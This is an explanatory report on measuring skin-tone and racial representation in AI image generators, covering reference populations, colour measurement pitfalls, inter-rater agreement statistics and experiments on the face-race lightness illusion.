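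*A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators* used 150 prompts naming occupations, places and surnames, with 100 images per prompt from each of three generators. Every prompt asked for an ID-style photo with a neutral expression and a clean background, which makes the faces easier to compare. However, few users ask for such photos, and a generator may depict different people in other styles.

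Raters or software then label each picture by race, skin tone or both. Finally, the auditor compares the labels with a reference distribution, which is the mix of people that the pictures are supposed to match. A common measure of the mismatch is the total variation distance:

$$\text{TVD}(P,Q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{x}|P(x)-Q(x)|$$

P(x) is the share of pictures in category x, and Q(x) is the share of the reference in that category. The distance is the fraction of pictures that would have to change category to match the reference. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that share no categories.

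### Compared with whom?

O'Malley, Veenhuizen and Ahmed (2024), in *Ensuring Appropriate Representation in Artificial Intelligence–Generated Medical Imagery*, asked the image generators DALL-E 3 and Midjourney for 100 photographs each of psoriasis, a skin disease. They also made a version of DALL-E 3 with added instructions to pick a skin tone at random for each request, so that the requested tones followed their distribution in the US population. Three raters labelled each image on a ten-shade scale from an immigration survey, and the median of their ratings became the consensus label. The researchers compared these labels with data from a 2012 US election survey that had used the same scale.

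The table applies the distance formula to their published counts. The last column uses an even spread, with 10% in each shade, instead of the US survey.

| Source of the skin tones | Distance from US survey | Distance from even spread |
|---|---|---|
| Midjourney | 53% | 79% |
| DALL-E 3 | 40% | 66% |
| DALL-E 3 with added instructions | 19% | 48% |
| The US survey itself | 0% | 32% |

Both unmodified generators produced too many light-skinned people compared with either the US survey or an even spread of skin tones. The modified version looks fairly representative compared with the survey but badly skewed compared with an even spread. However, a generator that matched the US population perfectly would also be 32% away from an even spread.

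O'Malley and colleagues concluded that the modified version closely matched the population because the difference had a p-value of .04, above their threshold of .01. Failing to reach such a strict threshold is weak evidence of a match. The instructions called for the six darker shades in 28% of requests, but the raters found them in 16% of the images. Either the generator lightened the people or the raters used the scale differently from the instructions, so the tone requested in a prompt is a poor substitute for a label.

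Generated images of an occupation can be compared with its workforce or with the country's population, and the results can differ. In *Demographic Representation of Generative Artificial Intelligence Images of Physicians* (2024), 82% of 1,000 generated doctors were White, compared with 63% of US physicians. Black doctors made up 12% of the images, which is twice their share of US physicians (6%) but close to the Black share of the US population (roughly 13%). The five platforms differed widely, and one made 29% of its doctors Black.

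The ranking of generators can also depend on the reference. *A Proxy-Based Method* found that the racial mix from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo was furthest from US census figures, with an average distance of 0.45, compared with 0.31 for both Flux Schnell and Google's Imagen 4 Fast. This was partly because it generated a large share of Asian faces, which would be closer to their share of the world population. It also produced the darkest and most varied skin tones of the three, so it would rank first in an audit of skin tone range, but last in one that treated distance from the census as bias.

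For medical images, the people who have the disease seem a more obvious reference population. *Demographic inaccuracies and biases in the depiction of patients* (2025) used this reference to test four generators and found that they showed too many White patients across all the diseases, and some women with prostate cancer. This choice is still debatable, because a medical student may need to see a rash on dark skin more often than it occurs locally.

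No fact about a generator can determine which reference is right. Only 5% of US lawyers are Black, and *A Proxy-Based Method* leaves schools and other institutions to decide whether pictures of lawyers should reproduce that figure. *Who Defines Fairness?* (2026) also does not specify a correct target and lets users choose one. Audits can instead compare a generator's images across prompts. Wilson, Ghosh and Caliskan tested three versions of Stable Diffusion with prompts naming 93 stigmatised identities, and in most cases the people had darker, redder and more uniform skin than people generated without those identities. This method works without census data, but the lighting must be similar from one prompt to the next.

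### Gemini Flash 2.5 Image and GPT Image 1.5

For *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, Roberto Balestri of the University of Bologna tested Google's Gemini Flash 2.5 Image and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 in the versions available in late January 2026. The four prompts were "a human being", "a person", "an individual" and "someone", each followed by "photorealistic". Balestri ran each prompt 400 times on each generator with default settings and kept all 3,200 images.

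To measure skin tone, software first evened out the contrast in each image and blended the result equally with the original. It then treated the brightest pixels in the background as white and adjusted the colours of the whole image accordingly. Balestri excluded the face when choosing the white reference because a method that adjusts the average colour of a picture to grey would wrongly neutralise warm skin in a close-up.

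Next, the software located the face and masked out the eyes, eyebrows, nostrils and mouth. It sorted the remaining skin pixels into four clusters of similar colour, selected the largest clusters until they covered at least 36% of the skin, and averaged their colours. This reduces the influence of glare and deep shadow. The software then matched the average colour to the nearest shade on the Monk, Fitzpatrick and PERLA scales. PERLA has 11 steps, with higher numbers for lighter skin.

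The study's best-known result, that over 96% of the people were White, comes from DeepFace, a separate program that guesses race from a face, and not from any of these measurements. DeepFace classified 3,085 of the 3,200 people as White (96.4%), including 96.9% of GPT's and 95.9% of Gemini's. It classified none of Gemini's 1,600 people as Black or Asian. The choice of reference population hardly matters for this result, because 96% is far above the White share of the United States or the world.

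The two generators differed much more in skin tone. The table gives the average Monk shade for each prompt and the number of images, out of 400, in the three darkest Fitzpatrick types. The counts are calculated from the published percentages.

| Prompt | GPT, average Monk shade | Gemini, average Monk shade | GPT, types IV–VI | Gemini, types IV–VI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a human being | 3.50 | 4.16 | 0 | 31 |
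| a person | 3.52 | 5.14 | 1 | 72 |
| an individual | 3.85 | 4.46 | 3 | 98 |
| someone | 3.42 | 4.49 | 0 | 44 |

The race and tone results are hard to reconcile. Gemini's images showed 245 people of type IV or darker, but DeepFace classified only 65 of all the people in them as non-White. At least 180 people of type IV or darker were therefore classified as White, which is possible. GPT's results are stranger, because DeepFace classified 38 people in its images as Black but only four people were of type IV or darker. At least 34 of the people classified as Black therefore had skin that the software matched to type III or lighter.

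DeepFace may have misjudged those faces, and Balestri treats its output as a consistent proxy rather than the truth. But the tone measurements may also be too light, since the swatches for Monk shades 3 and 4 are much lighter than any skin Cook and colleagues measured. The colour correction could be responsible. If it scales the brightest background pixels up to full white, it will lighten every face in front of a grey or dark wall. The comparison between the generators is more reliable than the shades themselves because both sets of images went through the same correction. A difference in their typical backgrounds could still distort it.

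OpenAI has since replaced GPT Image 1.5 twice. Its *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0, published in April, and its *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026), published in September, report tests for sexual, violent and other prohibited images. Neither reports a test of which skin tones the model depicts, so there is no official figure to compare with Balestri's.

### What human raters have labelled

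Human raters have also labelled generated people, but most of the published agreement figures, including those below, are for race rather than skin tone. They are usually given as kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. In *A Proxy-Based Method*, two raters reached a kappa of 0.79. In *Gender Disparities in Artificial Intelligence–Generated Images of Hospital Leadership* (2025), kappa was 0.67, and the raters disagreed about 23% of Midjourney's images. In *Beyond the stereotypes* (2024), a study of generated anaesthesiologists, it ranged from 0.13 to 0.87 depending on the prompt and the generator. In *Prompting Away Stereotypes?* (2025), four raters labelled the gender and race of people generated by DALL-E 3 and Imagen 4, and settled their disagreements by discussion.

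Race and skin tone labels are easy to confuse in studies that use both. In *Racial bias, colorism, and overcorrection*, Colombe, Krumer and colleagues (2025) studied foul calls in the Women's National Basketball Association, using photographs of real players and referees. Raters marked each person as Black or non-Black, and their labels agreed with those of a race classifier 94.8% of the time. Software, not the raters, measured skin tone, as L*. Black players' L* values ranged from about 21 to 71 and other players' from about 42 to 79. Because these ranges overlap so much, even perfect agreement on race would leave a player's skin tone uncertain.

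In *DebiasPI*, Bonna, Huang and colleagues (2025) had four raters look at the ten swatches of the Monk scale and place each generated person in one of three groups: light (shades 1 to 3), medium (4 to 6) or dark (7 to 10). On the first 40 images, kappa for pairs of raters ranged from 0.64 to 1.0, but the paper doesn't give a separate figure for skin tone, so the lowest value could belong to another attribute, such as age or body type. Pairs with lower agreement then re-evaluated images until kappa exceeded 0.8. The final figure therefore measures agreement after revision and is weak evidence of how often two people independently see the same tone.

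Bonna and colleagues asked DALL-E 3 to illustrate headlines about career success, and 93 of the 200 images had two panels, a before and an after. In 14 of those 93, the person's skin tone changed between the panels, and it became lighter every time. Three skin tone groups were enough to detect this change. A comparison within one image doesn't depend on an outside reference, and only a large rating error would reverse it.

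Bonna and colleagues also found that balancing race does not balance skin tone. When they made DALL-E 3 choose from a list of nine races, software classified the skin as medium brown in all 50 images. An auditor who counted only races would have judged the images diverse and missed how little the skin tones varied.

### One portrait for each prompt

In *GLEaN*, Ding, Bent and Wendell (2026) labelled the skin tone of one composite portrait per prompt instead of hundreds of separate faces. They gave 40 prompts, such as "a doctor" and "a felon", to the generator Stable Diffusion XL, aligned the faces from each prompt, and took the median colour at every position to make the portrait. Software then isolated the skin in each portrait, found its median colour and matched it to the nearest shade on the Monk scale.

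The six portraits of criminal roles had an average shade of 8.2, and the six of marginalised people, such as refugees and immigrants, averaged 7.8. The average for 17 white-collar and high-status roles was 5.9. The lightest portraits, including the doctor and the software engineer, had a shade of 5, and the darkest, the convict and the deportee, had a shade of 9.

A composite does not show how much the original pictures vary. If 60 of 100 faces are light-skinned and 40 are dark-skinned, the median comes from the light-skinned majority, so a generator that drew only light-skinned people could produce much the same portrait. The method can therefore show that the typical images for "felon" and "doctor" differ, but not how many dark-skinned doctors the generator makes.

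Human judgments provide some support for the software's results. Ding and colleagues showed 291 Americans either the portraits or a table of figures. Those who saw the portraits also judged the people in criminal roles to be darker-skinned and those in white-collar roles to be lighter-skinned, although the researchers acknowledge that some may have been reporting what they already expected of AI.

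### Light that looks like skin

Suppose a generator draws the same face twice, first in even light and then with half as much light. If the skin's lightness (L*) is 60 in the first image, it falls to about 44 in the second. By lightness alone, the nearest Monk swatch changes from shade 6 to shade 7.

Warm light can also make a face match a darker swatch, even when the face stays equally bright. The Monk swatches get yellower as well as darker from shade 1 to shade 6, and b*, the yellow-blue value, rises from about 5 to 27. A pale face with L* = 85, a* = 3 and b* = 10 is closest to shade 2. If golden evening light raises b* to 18 and changes nothing else, the closest swatch is shade 4. A generator that often produces sunset scenes can therefore seem to depict darker-skinned people.

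This matters most when the lighting differs between prompts. Ding and colleagues describe no correction for lighting, and a picture of a prisoner may well be more dimly lit than one of a receptionist. Dimmer lighting could explain part of the gap between criminal and white-collar portraits, but probably not all of it. The gap is more than two shades, and on this part of the scale the light would have to fall by more than half to produce it.

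Colour correction software estimates the light in the room where a photograph was taken. A generated image has no real light to estimate, so the software has to treat the brightest patch of background as white. If that patch is a cream wall, the correction will make the skin too blue.

Audits may disagree about pale skin because they treat lighting differently. Bonna and colleagues, who averaged uncorrected face pixels, reported that DALL-E 3 could not produce the four palest Monk shades even when they asked for mostly light skin. None of the *GLEaN* portraits was lighter than shade 5. But after Balestri's correction, the average GPT face was between shades 3 and 4. Few faces reach the four palest swatches without bright light or a lightening correction, so these shades may be missing from the first two audits because of the scale and the measurement rather than the generators.

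Makeup can also change measured colour, because the software cannot separate it from bare skin. Balestri noticed that generated women often wore blush and warm-toned makeup, and suggested that this helps explain why women had darker measured skin than men. The averages by prompt don't fit this explanation well, though. "Someone" was the only prompt for which GPT produced mostly women (72.5%), and it also had the lightest average skin of GPT's four prompts.

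## Studies of agreement between raters

Many audits depend on labels that a few people chose by eye, so it matters whether other people would have chosen the same ones. Researchers have tested this by having several raters label the same images. Their results can look contradictory because exact agreement and reliability statistics measure different things. In one recent dataset, two raters chose the same shade less than 40% of the time, yet a standard reliability statistic was above 0.9.

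### Exact agreement, off-by-one agreement and ICC

Exact agreement is the share of cases in which two raters choose the same shade. Off-by-one agreement also counts neighbouring shades, so a 4 and a 5 agree but a 4 and a 6 do not. The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from differences between the people rated:

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\text{variance between people}}{\text{variance between people} + \text{variance of rating errors}}$$

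Suppose the people in a test set are spread evenly over the ten Monk shades, which gives a variance of 8.25. Each rater makes random errors with a standard deviation of 0.9 shades, so the error variance is 0.81. The intraclass correlation (ICC) is then 8.25/9.06, or about 0.91. But the difference between two raters' scores for the same person includes both raters' errors, so its standard deviation is 0.9 × √2, or about 1.27 shades, and the difference rounds to zero only about 31% of the time.

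The table compares this case with two others. In the second row, the same raters label people spread evenly over only shades 4 to 6. In the third, both raters pick at random from the ten shades.

| Case | Exact agreement | Off-by-one agreement | ICC |
|---|---|---|---|
| People on shades 1 to 10 | 31% | 76% | 0.91 |
| People on shades 4 to 6 | 31% | 76% | 0.45 |
| Random choice | 10% | 28% | 0 |

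The ICC halves in the second row because the people differ less from one another in skin tone, while the raters' errors are the same size as in the first row. The ICC therefore depends on the people being rated as well as on the raters, and a researcher can raise it by choosing faces with more varied skin tones.

Off-by-one agreement counts two labels as matching if they are at most one step apart, so raters often agree by chance. On the ten-shade Monk scale, two raters can give 100 pairs of labels, of which 10 are identical and 18 are one shade apart, so raters guessing at random would agree 28% of the time. On the six-type Fitzpatrick scale, they would agree 44% of the time. A result of 90% is therefore more impressive on the Monk scale.

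The ICC also has several versions, which differ in whether they count a consistent difference in level between raters as error. If one rater always chooses a shade one step darker than a colleague, their exact agreement is zero, but an ICC that ignores level is 1. Some versions measure the reliability of a single rating, while others measure that of the average of several ratings, which is always higher.

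### Photographers, crowdworkers and Monk's own labels

The largest of these studies is by Schumann and colleagues at Google. They wanted to test whether raters could use the Monk scale as its inventor intended, which required pictures with a reference label. They built the Monk Skin Tone Examples set (MST-E), which has 1,515 images and 31 videos of 19 models. The models cover all ten shades, though shades 7 and 10 have only one model each. Each model's pictures were taken within four hours, so tanning cannot explain differences between them. Pose, expression and lighting vary, and some models also wore face masks.

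One author proposed a shade for each person, and Monk, another author, made the final decision. Monk then picked the picture that best represented each person's skin, and the team paired it with a worse-lit picture of the same person.

Five photographers in India and five in the United States labelled these pairs. They saw the well-lit pictures first and the badly lit ones about a week later, mixed each time with similar pictures of other people, which made it harder to repeat an answer from memory. The consensus label, the median of a country's five answers, fell within one step of Monk's label 88.9% of the time in India and 83.4% in the United States.

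For the main experiment, the team trained professional data labellers in India, the Philippines, Brazil, Hungary and Ghana, none of whom had special expertise in skin tone. Five people in each country rated each image, so every image received 25 ratings. Raters saw the face next to the whole photograph so they could allow for the lighting. The team also mixed the MST-E images into a much larger collection to stop raters from recognising the same 19 faces.

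Within each country, the ICC for a single rating was 0.86 to 0.94 when the team pooled all the pictures of each person. It was 0.90 to 0.96 for the well-lit pictures and 0.82 to 0.95 for the badly lit ones. The study does not report how often raters chose the same shade, but the calculation above gives a rough estimate. The 19 models are spread almost evenly over the scale, so an ICC of 0.86 to 0.94 implies errors with a standard deviation of about 0.7 to 1.1 shades. Two raters would then choose the same shade 25% to 38% of the time.

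The median of all 25 ratings was within one step of Monk's label for 18 of the 19 people, or 94.7%. This is stronger evidence than agreement among the raters alone, because Monk was not one of them. But with only 19 people, the true rate could be anywhere from about 74% to nearly 100%. The average distance from Monk's label was 0.78 shades for both well-lit and badly lit pictures. Since nearly all the medians were within one step, an average that high means that most of them missed Monk's exact shade.

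An error of one step is acceptable in an audit that compares shades 1 to 3 with shades 8 to 10, but it is too large for an audit that reports a separate error rate for each shade, because most of the people counted under shade 7 might belong under 6 or 8.

Schumann and colleagues then repeated the study on Open Images, a large collection of ordinary photographs. Raters in the same five countries labelled 86,809 faces in 41,471 pictures, and the ICC was between 0.875 and 0.91. Raters were about as consistent on these photographs as on the arranged ones. Monk did not label these faces, so the result shows only how closely the raters agreed with each other.

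### Differences between countries

The photographers' labels gave the first evidence that location matters, but it was weak. Schumann and colleagues tested 36 pictures for a difference between photographers in India and those in the United States. They found three significant differences at the 5% level, when chance alone would produce about two. In the clearest case, a model whom Monk had labelled a 6, most of the photographers in India chose shades 3 to 5, while those in the United States tended to choose 5 to 7.

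The crowd results are firmer, with ratings differing significantly by country on both MST-E and Open Images. With around two million ratings, though, even a trivial difference would be statistically significant. In every country, the median rating was on average less than one shade from Monk's label, which limits how far apart the countries can be. Two countries could still differ by more than a shade on average if one tended to err towards light and the other towards dark.

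The study suggests that people in different places have different mental models of the ten shades. This is plausible, but the study did not test the effect of the task's language, and raters in different countries may also have used different screens.

### How many ratings an image needs

Averaging several ratings cancels some of their random errors. The Spearman-Brown formula predicts the reliability of an average of k ratings from the reliability r of one:

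$$R_k = \frac{k\,r}{1+(k-1)\,r}$$

The lowest ICC that any country reached on the badly lit pictures was 0.82. With r = 0.82, the formula gives 2.46/2.64, or 0.93, for three ratings and 8.2/8.38, or 0.98, for ten. The typical error of the average falls from about 0.8 shades to about 0.4, although the two values differ little because both are close to the maximum of 1.

Schumann and colleagues used this formula to decide how many raters to recommend. One rater in each of five regions is probably enough for good pictures, but two in each region, or ten ratings in total, are better for difficult pictures or when the quality is unknown. Three ratings per picture is usual. The team spent about $780,000 on crowd ratings, or very roughly 35 cents each. At that price, ten ratings for each of 100,000 faces would cost about $350,000, compared with $105,000 for three. They suggest that someone with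 less money could label only well-lit pictures, although this would miss failures in poor light.

The formula assumes that raters' errors are independent. Ten raters from one country may share a tendency to rate people as lighter, and averaging their answers does not remove it. This is why the advice specifies regions as well as a number of raters. Mixing regions produces a compromise between their tendencies, so the result still depends on which regions the researchers included.

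The same paper also suggests that auditors who know where a system will be used should consider hiring raters from that region, although the authors did not test this. Ghanaian raters hired for a product intended for Ghana could assign different labels than a panel drawn from five regions would. If the aim is to record how a person looks to the people around them, the Ghanaian raters seem the better choice.

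### A dataset with one main rater

*Skin Tone in the Wild* relied mainly on one rater, who labelled all 3,564 people in the dataset. Two others independently labelled 1,000 of them, 100 from each Monk shade. The interface showed each person's pictures beside reference images from MST-E, some of them dimly lit or with part of the face covered. Raters had a ten-page protocol with instructions to judge only the visible skin and make no inferences from race or lighting.

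Pairs of raters chose the same shade for 38.8% of people on average and were within one step for 88%. The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) was 0.939, which is consistent with these figures. In a group spread evenly over ten shades, an ICC of 0.939 implies errors of about 0.73 shades, which would lead pairs of raters to choose the same shade about 37% of the time and be within one step about 85% of the time.

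Spreading the sample evenly across the shades raised the ICC considerably. If the same raters had labelled people spread over shades 3 to 5, where many photograph collections are concentrated, their ICC would have been about 0.55. Selecting 100 people per shade was still sensible, because it tested the raters on the rare shades as thoroughly as on the common ones.

This version of the ICC, known as ICC3, ignores whether one rater's labels are consistently lighter or darker than another's. The paper also reports Krippendorff's alpha, which is on the same scale as kappa and does count such differences. Alpha was 0.935, so the main rater's labels cannot have been much lighter or darker overall than the other two raters'.

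The paper describes 38.8% agreement as respectable because, it says, earlier dermatology studies found less than 40% on scales of six to eight tones. This understates some of the earlier results, since dermatologists in one 2022 study reached 50% to 55% on six types. The more serious limitation is that only one rater labeled each of 2,564 people, so averaging cannot cancel that rater's errors.

### Studies with much lower agreement

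Cu, Dundas and colleagues (2025) found lower agreement with the same ten shades in *Validity of two subjective skin tone scales*. Three raters judged the forehead and both cheeks of 90 surgical patients at a veterans' hospital in San Francisco. Each rater saw three images of each area. The ICC on the Monk scale was 0.64, with a confidence interval from 0.02 to 0.85, and alpha was 0.41.

Even 0.64 overstates the reliability of a single rating, because it describes the average of all three raters' scores. The Spearman-Brown formula gives about 0.37 for a single rating, compared with at least 0.82 in Google's study.

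Each rater was self-consistent, and the three ranked the patients in much the same order from light to dark (Kendall's W was 0.85, where 1 means identical rankings). Much of the disagreement was therefore about where on the scale to place the patients. Two of the raters agreed fairly well with each other, with a weighted kappa of 0.64 (a kappa that gives partial credit for near misses), but the third agreed much less with either of them, at 0.36 and 0.30. With only three raters, one person who uses the scale differently can greatly reduce overall agreement.

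Other features of the study probably lowered the ICC too. The patients were less varied than the MST-E models, the raters saw small crops of skin instead of whole photographs, and their screens were not standardised.

Cu and colleagues also asked the patients to rate themselves. Raters tended to give a darker shade to patients who had chosen a light one, and a lighter shade to those who had chosen a dark one. Cu and colleagues suggest that raters avoid the ends of the scale. Some of this pattern would appear even if they didn't, because a patient who picks an extreme shade by mistake will usually get a more moderate one from somebody else. The patients also had no mirror, so they may have been thinking of skin that the images didn't show.

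In *Analysis of Manual and Automated Skin Tone Assignments*, Krishnapriya, Pangelinan and colleagues tried to remove disagreement caused by the photographs. They used the known grey of the background to correct the colours in 1,871 mugshot-style images of African-American men. Six raters worked in the same laboratory, with example faces on display for each of six skin types modelled on the Fitzpatrick scale.

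All six raters chose the same type for 2.5% of the images. Their answers spanned at most two neighbouring types for 51.6% of the images, and at most three for 1,604 of the 1,871 images. The paper gives this last share as 87.7%, but the correct figure is 85.7%.

The 2.5% is not comparable with the 38.8% in *Skin Tone in the Wild*, because unanimity among six people is much harder to reach than agreement between two. If each rater has a 54% chance of choosing the most popular type for an image, and otherwise picks one of its two neighbours, all six will agree about 2.5% of the time and two will agree about 40% of the time. The raters may therefore have been about as consistent as those in the other study, though they used a coarser scale and better-controlled pictures.

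The study does not report an ICC. It would probably have been low however the raters performed, because nearly all the men were near type V and the consensus labels had a standard deviation of only 0.65 types. The result is still useful to an auditor who wants to compare lighter-skinned and darker-skinned people within one racial group, where differences in skin tone are so small that labels off by one type can hide them.

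### Dermatologists and crowds

In *Towards Transparency in Dermatology Image Datasets*, Groh, Harris and colleagues (2022) compared experts with crowds on 320 textbook pictures of skin conditions. Three dermatologists, a crowd from the company Scale AI and another from Centaur Labs estimated the Fitzpatrick type in each picture. An algorithm also estimated it from the pixels.

The table shows how closely each source's labels matched those of the individual dermatologists. The correlation measures how closely two sets of labels rise and fall together, so it is unaffected if one set is darker than the other by the same amount on every image.

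| Source | Same type | Within one type | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another dermatologist | 50–55% | 92–94% | 0.84–0.86 |
| Scale AI crowd | 48–58% | 91–94% | 0.86–0.88 |
| Centaur Labs crowd | 38–43% | 79–88% | 0.83–0.88 |
| Pixel algorithm | 27–40% | 69–76% | 0.52–0.57 |

The Scale AI crowd matched the dermatologists about as well as they matched one another. The Centaur crowd's labels had a similar correlation with the dermatologists' labels but were exactly the same less often. This crowd must have ranked the pictures much as the dermatologists did while using the six types somewhat differently. The algorithm did clearly worse, even though the researchers had set its thresholds to fit the experts' labels. More than half of the pictures were of type II or III, and random guesses in the same proportions as the dermatologists' labels would be within one type of those labels about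 57% of the time.

A single crowdworker may agree with a dermatologist less closely than a crowd does. Scale AI supplied at least 378 ratings for every textbook picture. To test smaller crowds, Groh and colleagues drew random samples of these ratings and compared their average with the first dermatologist's labels. The correlation was 0.74 with three ratings, 0.84 with 12 and about 0.86 with 24, and it levelled off at about 0.88. Adding more crowdworkers could not bring it close to 1, because the dermatologist's labels also contain errors.

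These figures closely fit the Spearman-Brown formula if a single rating has a reliability of about 0.45, roughly half that of the raters in Google's study, who were trained and judged people instead of diseased skin. At 0.45, ten ratings give a reliability of 0.89, and it takes about 16 to reach the 0.93 that three of Google's raters achieve on badly lit pictures. The number of raters needed therefore varies between projects. An auditor can estimate it by having several people label a small sample, calculating the reliability of a single rating and applying the formula.

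Centaur Labs varied the number of raters per picture. It collected ratings until one answer led every other by three votes, and took the most popular answer if none had that lead after 20 ratings. An easy picture might need only three raters, which leaves more of the budget for difficult ones.

Some of the experts' errors were systematic. When the first two dermatologists chose different types, the second chose the darker one in 103 of 149 cases. The second put 30 pictures in type VI, and the first put 13 there. An auditor studying the darkest skin would therefore have more than twice as many pictures using the second dermatologist's labels, even though the two sets of labels had a correlation of 0.84. This casts some doubt on benchmarks that rely on a single dermatologist, such as the one in "Gender Shades".

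Crowdworkers could report a label as wrong, and they did so for the first dermatologist's labels on 12 pictures. For five of these, the second dermatologist and both crowds agreed that the label was off by one type. For six, the second dermatologist agreed with the first, while both crowds disagreed.

Experts seem to have an advantage on difficult pictures. Groh and colleagues had the two crowds label a larger set of 16,577 images, and the crowds differed by more than one type on about a tenth of those with usable labels. The dermatologists then labelled 70 of these harder images and 70 easier ones, on which the crowds had been close. On the easier images, the experts' labels had correlations of 0.83 to 0.87 with one another, and the crowds' labels correlated with the experts' just as strongly. On the harder images, the correlations fell to 0.59 to 0.66 among experts and 0.32 to 0.63 between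 crowds and experts.

The crowds did worse partly because the researchers chose images on which two crowds differed by more than one type. Both crowds could not match an expert on these images, so at least one was bound to do badly. But the dermatologists, who played no part in the selection, also disagreed more on them, which suggests that the images are harder to label. The paper recommends sending such cases to an expert. Because the experts agreed so weakly, several would be better than one, and an auditor should also consider marking the label as uncertain.

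### Errors that raters share

These measures compare raters with one another, so they do not detect errors that all the raters share. If every rater labels every person one shade too light, exact agreement, off-by-one agreement and the ICC are the same as if every label were correct. Comparing the labels with a reference can also miss this error if labels within one step of the reference count as correct.

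Photographs can cause raters to make the same error. In *Evaluating skin tone scales for dermatologic dataset labeling*, Weir, Li and colleagues (2025) had two raters judge the skin of 64 patients in person on the Monk scale. The raters agreed well, with a weighted kappa of 0.75. Labels made from photographs of the same patients under white light were on average 0.70 shades lighter. Raters who saw only the photographs could agree just as well without anyone noticing the shift. Weir and colleagues warn that high agreement does not guarantee accuracy.

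Judging scales by agreement alone also favours coarse ones, since a scale with a single shade would produce perfect agreement but no information. The same raters agreed less when they used a Pantone guide with 138 shades, with a kappa of 0.45 for how dark the skin was and 0.37 for its undertone. This does not prove that the Pantone labels were further from the patients' real skin colour.

Some shared errors raise the ICC. Suppose people are spread evenly over shades 3 to 8, and raters make random errors of 0.9 shades as before. The variance between people is 2.92 and the ICC is 0.78. If all the raters also exaggerate, pushing everyone on shades 3 to 5 one step lighter and everyone on shades 6 to 8 one step darker, the variance between people rises to 6.92 and the ICC to 0.90. The raters then look more reliable even though their labels for each person are off by one shade on average.

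Raters could exaggerate in this way if they guessed a person's race and adjusted the shade to match. Barrett and colleagues found that raters agreed more on portraits than on pictures of skin showing little or none of the face, and suggest that the faces may have led raters to rely on race. Krishnapriya and colleagues worried that their six raters may have realised that all the men were African American and chosen darker types as a result. They planned to show only a patch of skin in future studies, which might well lower agreement even if it made the labels more accurate.

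## Experiments on what changes a rater's judgement

Agreement studies can suggest that raters rely on race, but they can't confirm it, because pictures that differ in one way usually differ in others. Psychologists have tested this more directly by changing one thing at a time, such as the face, its surroundings or the scale, and observing whether the judgement changes. How much the results matter depends on the purpose of the label. If raters see someone's skin as darker than it is because they recognise the person as Black, their labels will be wrong as estimates of measured tone but may still accurately record how other people see that person.

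### Two faces of equal lightness

The psychologists Daniel Levin and Mahzarin Banaji published the best-known experiments in 2006. They made greyscale composites of typical Black and White faces and gave them the same average luminance (the amount of light coming from an image). The Black face still looked darker. *Is Low-Level Visual Experience Cognitively Penetrable?* (Bitter, 2014) describes their four experiments.

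In the first experiment, reported in *The "face race lightness illusion"* (Laeng, Kiambarua and colleagues, 2018), participants adjusted the brightness of one face until it matched another. When they adjusted a Black face to match a White one, they set it 2.9 steps brighter on average, on the 256-step scale of pixel brightness. When they adjusted a White face to match a Black one, they set it 1.4 steps darker. These effects are small, since 2.9 steps on a standard screen is about one unit of L*, while neighbouring shades on the Colorimetric scale are more than five units apart. A bias of this size would change the label only for people close to the border between two shades.

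The second experiment used a racially ambiguous face. One group first saw it labelled "White" beside a typical Black face, and the other saw it labelled "Black" beside a typical White face. Each participant then saw the ambiguous face alone and matched a grey patch to it. The group that had seen the label "White" chose a lighter patch, and the effect was larger than in the first experiment. Both groups judged the same image, so the image itself cannot explain the difference. But the label and the companion face changed together, and a face can look lighter after people have seen it next to a darker one.

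In the third experiment, Levin and Banaji replaced the composites with line drawings filled with a uniform grey. The effect was smaller but in the same direction, whether the lines were dark or light. In the fourth, participants decided as quickly as possible whether two faces were of the same race, ignoring any difference in brightness. They were slowest when the Black face was slightly lighter than the White one, which suggests that the two looked most alike then.

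Participants may have guessed what answer the researchers expected. In *Can you experience 'top-down' effects on perception?*, Firestone and Scholl (2014) point out that the instructions described the study as being about "how people perceive the shading of faces of different races". They also find it suspicious that the bias appeared when both faces were of the same race. If Black faces look darker than they are, participants should see both the face they adjust and the face they match as darker, so the distortions should cancel out. Bitter accepts that some of the effect may come from how people answered, but adds that the effect was larger when the faces differed in race. It is also hard to explain the reaction times by participants trying to please the researchers.

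Philosophers have debated these experiments because they seem to show that beliefs can alter what people see. Finley (2022), in *A defense of cognitive penetration and the face-race lightness illusion*, still considers them good evidence for this. In similar experiments on fruit, people seemed to see a grey banana as slightly yellow, and the effect was weaker for line drawings. Finley argues that drawings should produce a weaker effect because they look less like the bananas people remember. The same reasoning could explain the weak effect for drawn faces. The debate matters less for skin tone labels, since a rater will choose the same shade whether they see a face as darker or merely report it as darker.

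### Race or the photographs

Whether race causes the bias at all matters more to auditors. Two images with the same average luminance can differ in where their light and dark parts are. Firestone and Scholl noticed that the Black face had a darker jaw and seemed glossier, with bright patches on the cheekbones and brow, while the White face had darker eyes. To test whether such differences were enough to cause the bias, they blurred both faces so heavily that 83% of 100 online participants thought the faces were the same race.

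They then considered only the 65 participants who had seen no racial difference and had not suspected the purpose of the study. Of these, 47 (72%) still judged the blurred Black face to be darker. In this experiment and three follow-ups combined, 345 out of 537 (64%) did so, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Something in the images other than recognised race therefore contributes to the illusion.

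Firestone and Scholl acknowledge that race could still be responsible when the faces are clear. The blur also may not have removed every sign of race. When participants had to choose from four racial categories, 29% chose African American for the blurred Black face and 8% chose it for the blurred White face. Some participants may have chosen it for the Black face because that face looked darker.

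Laeng and colleagues showed versions of the same two faces to 822 people online and asked which was darker or lighter. About 78% of the answers matched the illusion, with no significant difference between African, Asian and European respondents. The researchers also turned the faces upside down, which makes race harder to recognise without changing any pixel values. Across all the pairs, including some with a racially ambiguous face, the share of answers matching the illusion fell from 75% to 64%. This suggests that both explanations are partly right. If only the brightness pattern mattered, turning the faces over should have made little difference. If only race mattered, the bias should have fallen further, unless people could still recognise race in many of the upside-down faces.

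Laeng and colleagues then proposed an explanation based on how observers' eyes respond to the faces. They tracked the gaze of 81 students in Oslo and Tokyo. The students looked relatively more at the eyes of the Black face, which were brighter than those of the White face, and relatively more at the nose of the White face, which was darker. Pupils narrow in response to brightness, and the students' pupils were at most about 2% narrower for the Black face, letting in about 3% less light. According to this account, people look at the parts of a face that produce the overall lightness they expect. But a narrower pupil also dims everything else in view, including the other face, so the explanation works only if people compare what they see in separate glances.

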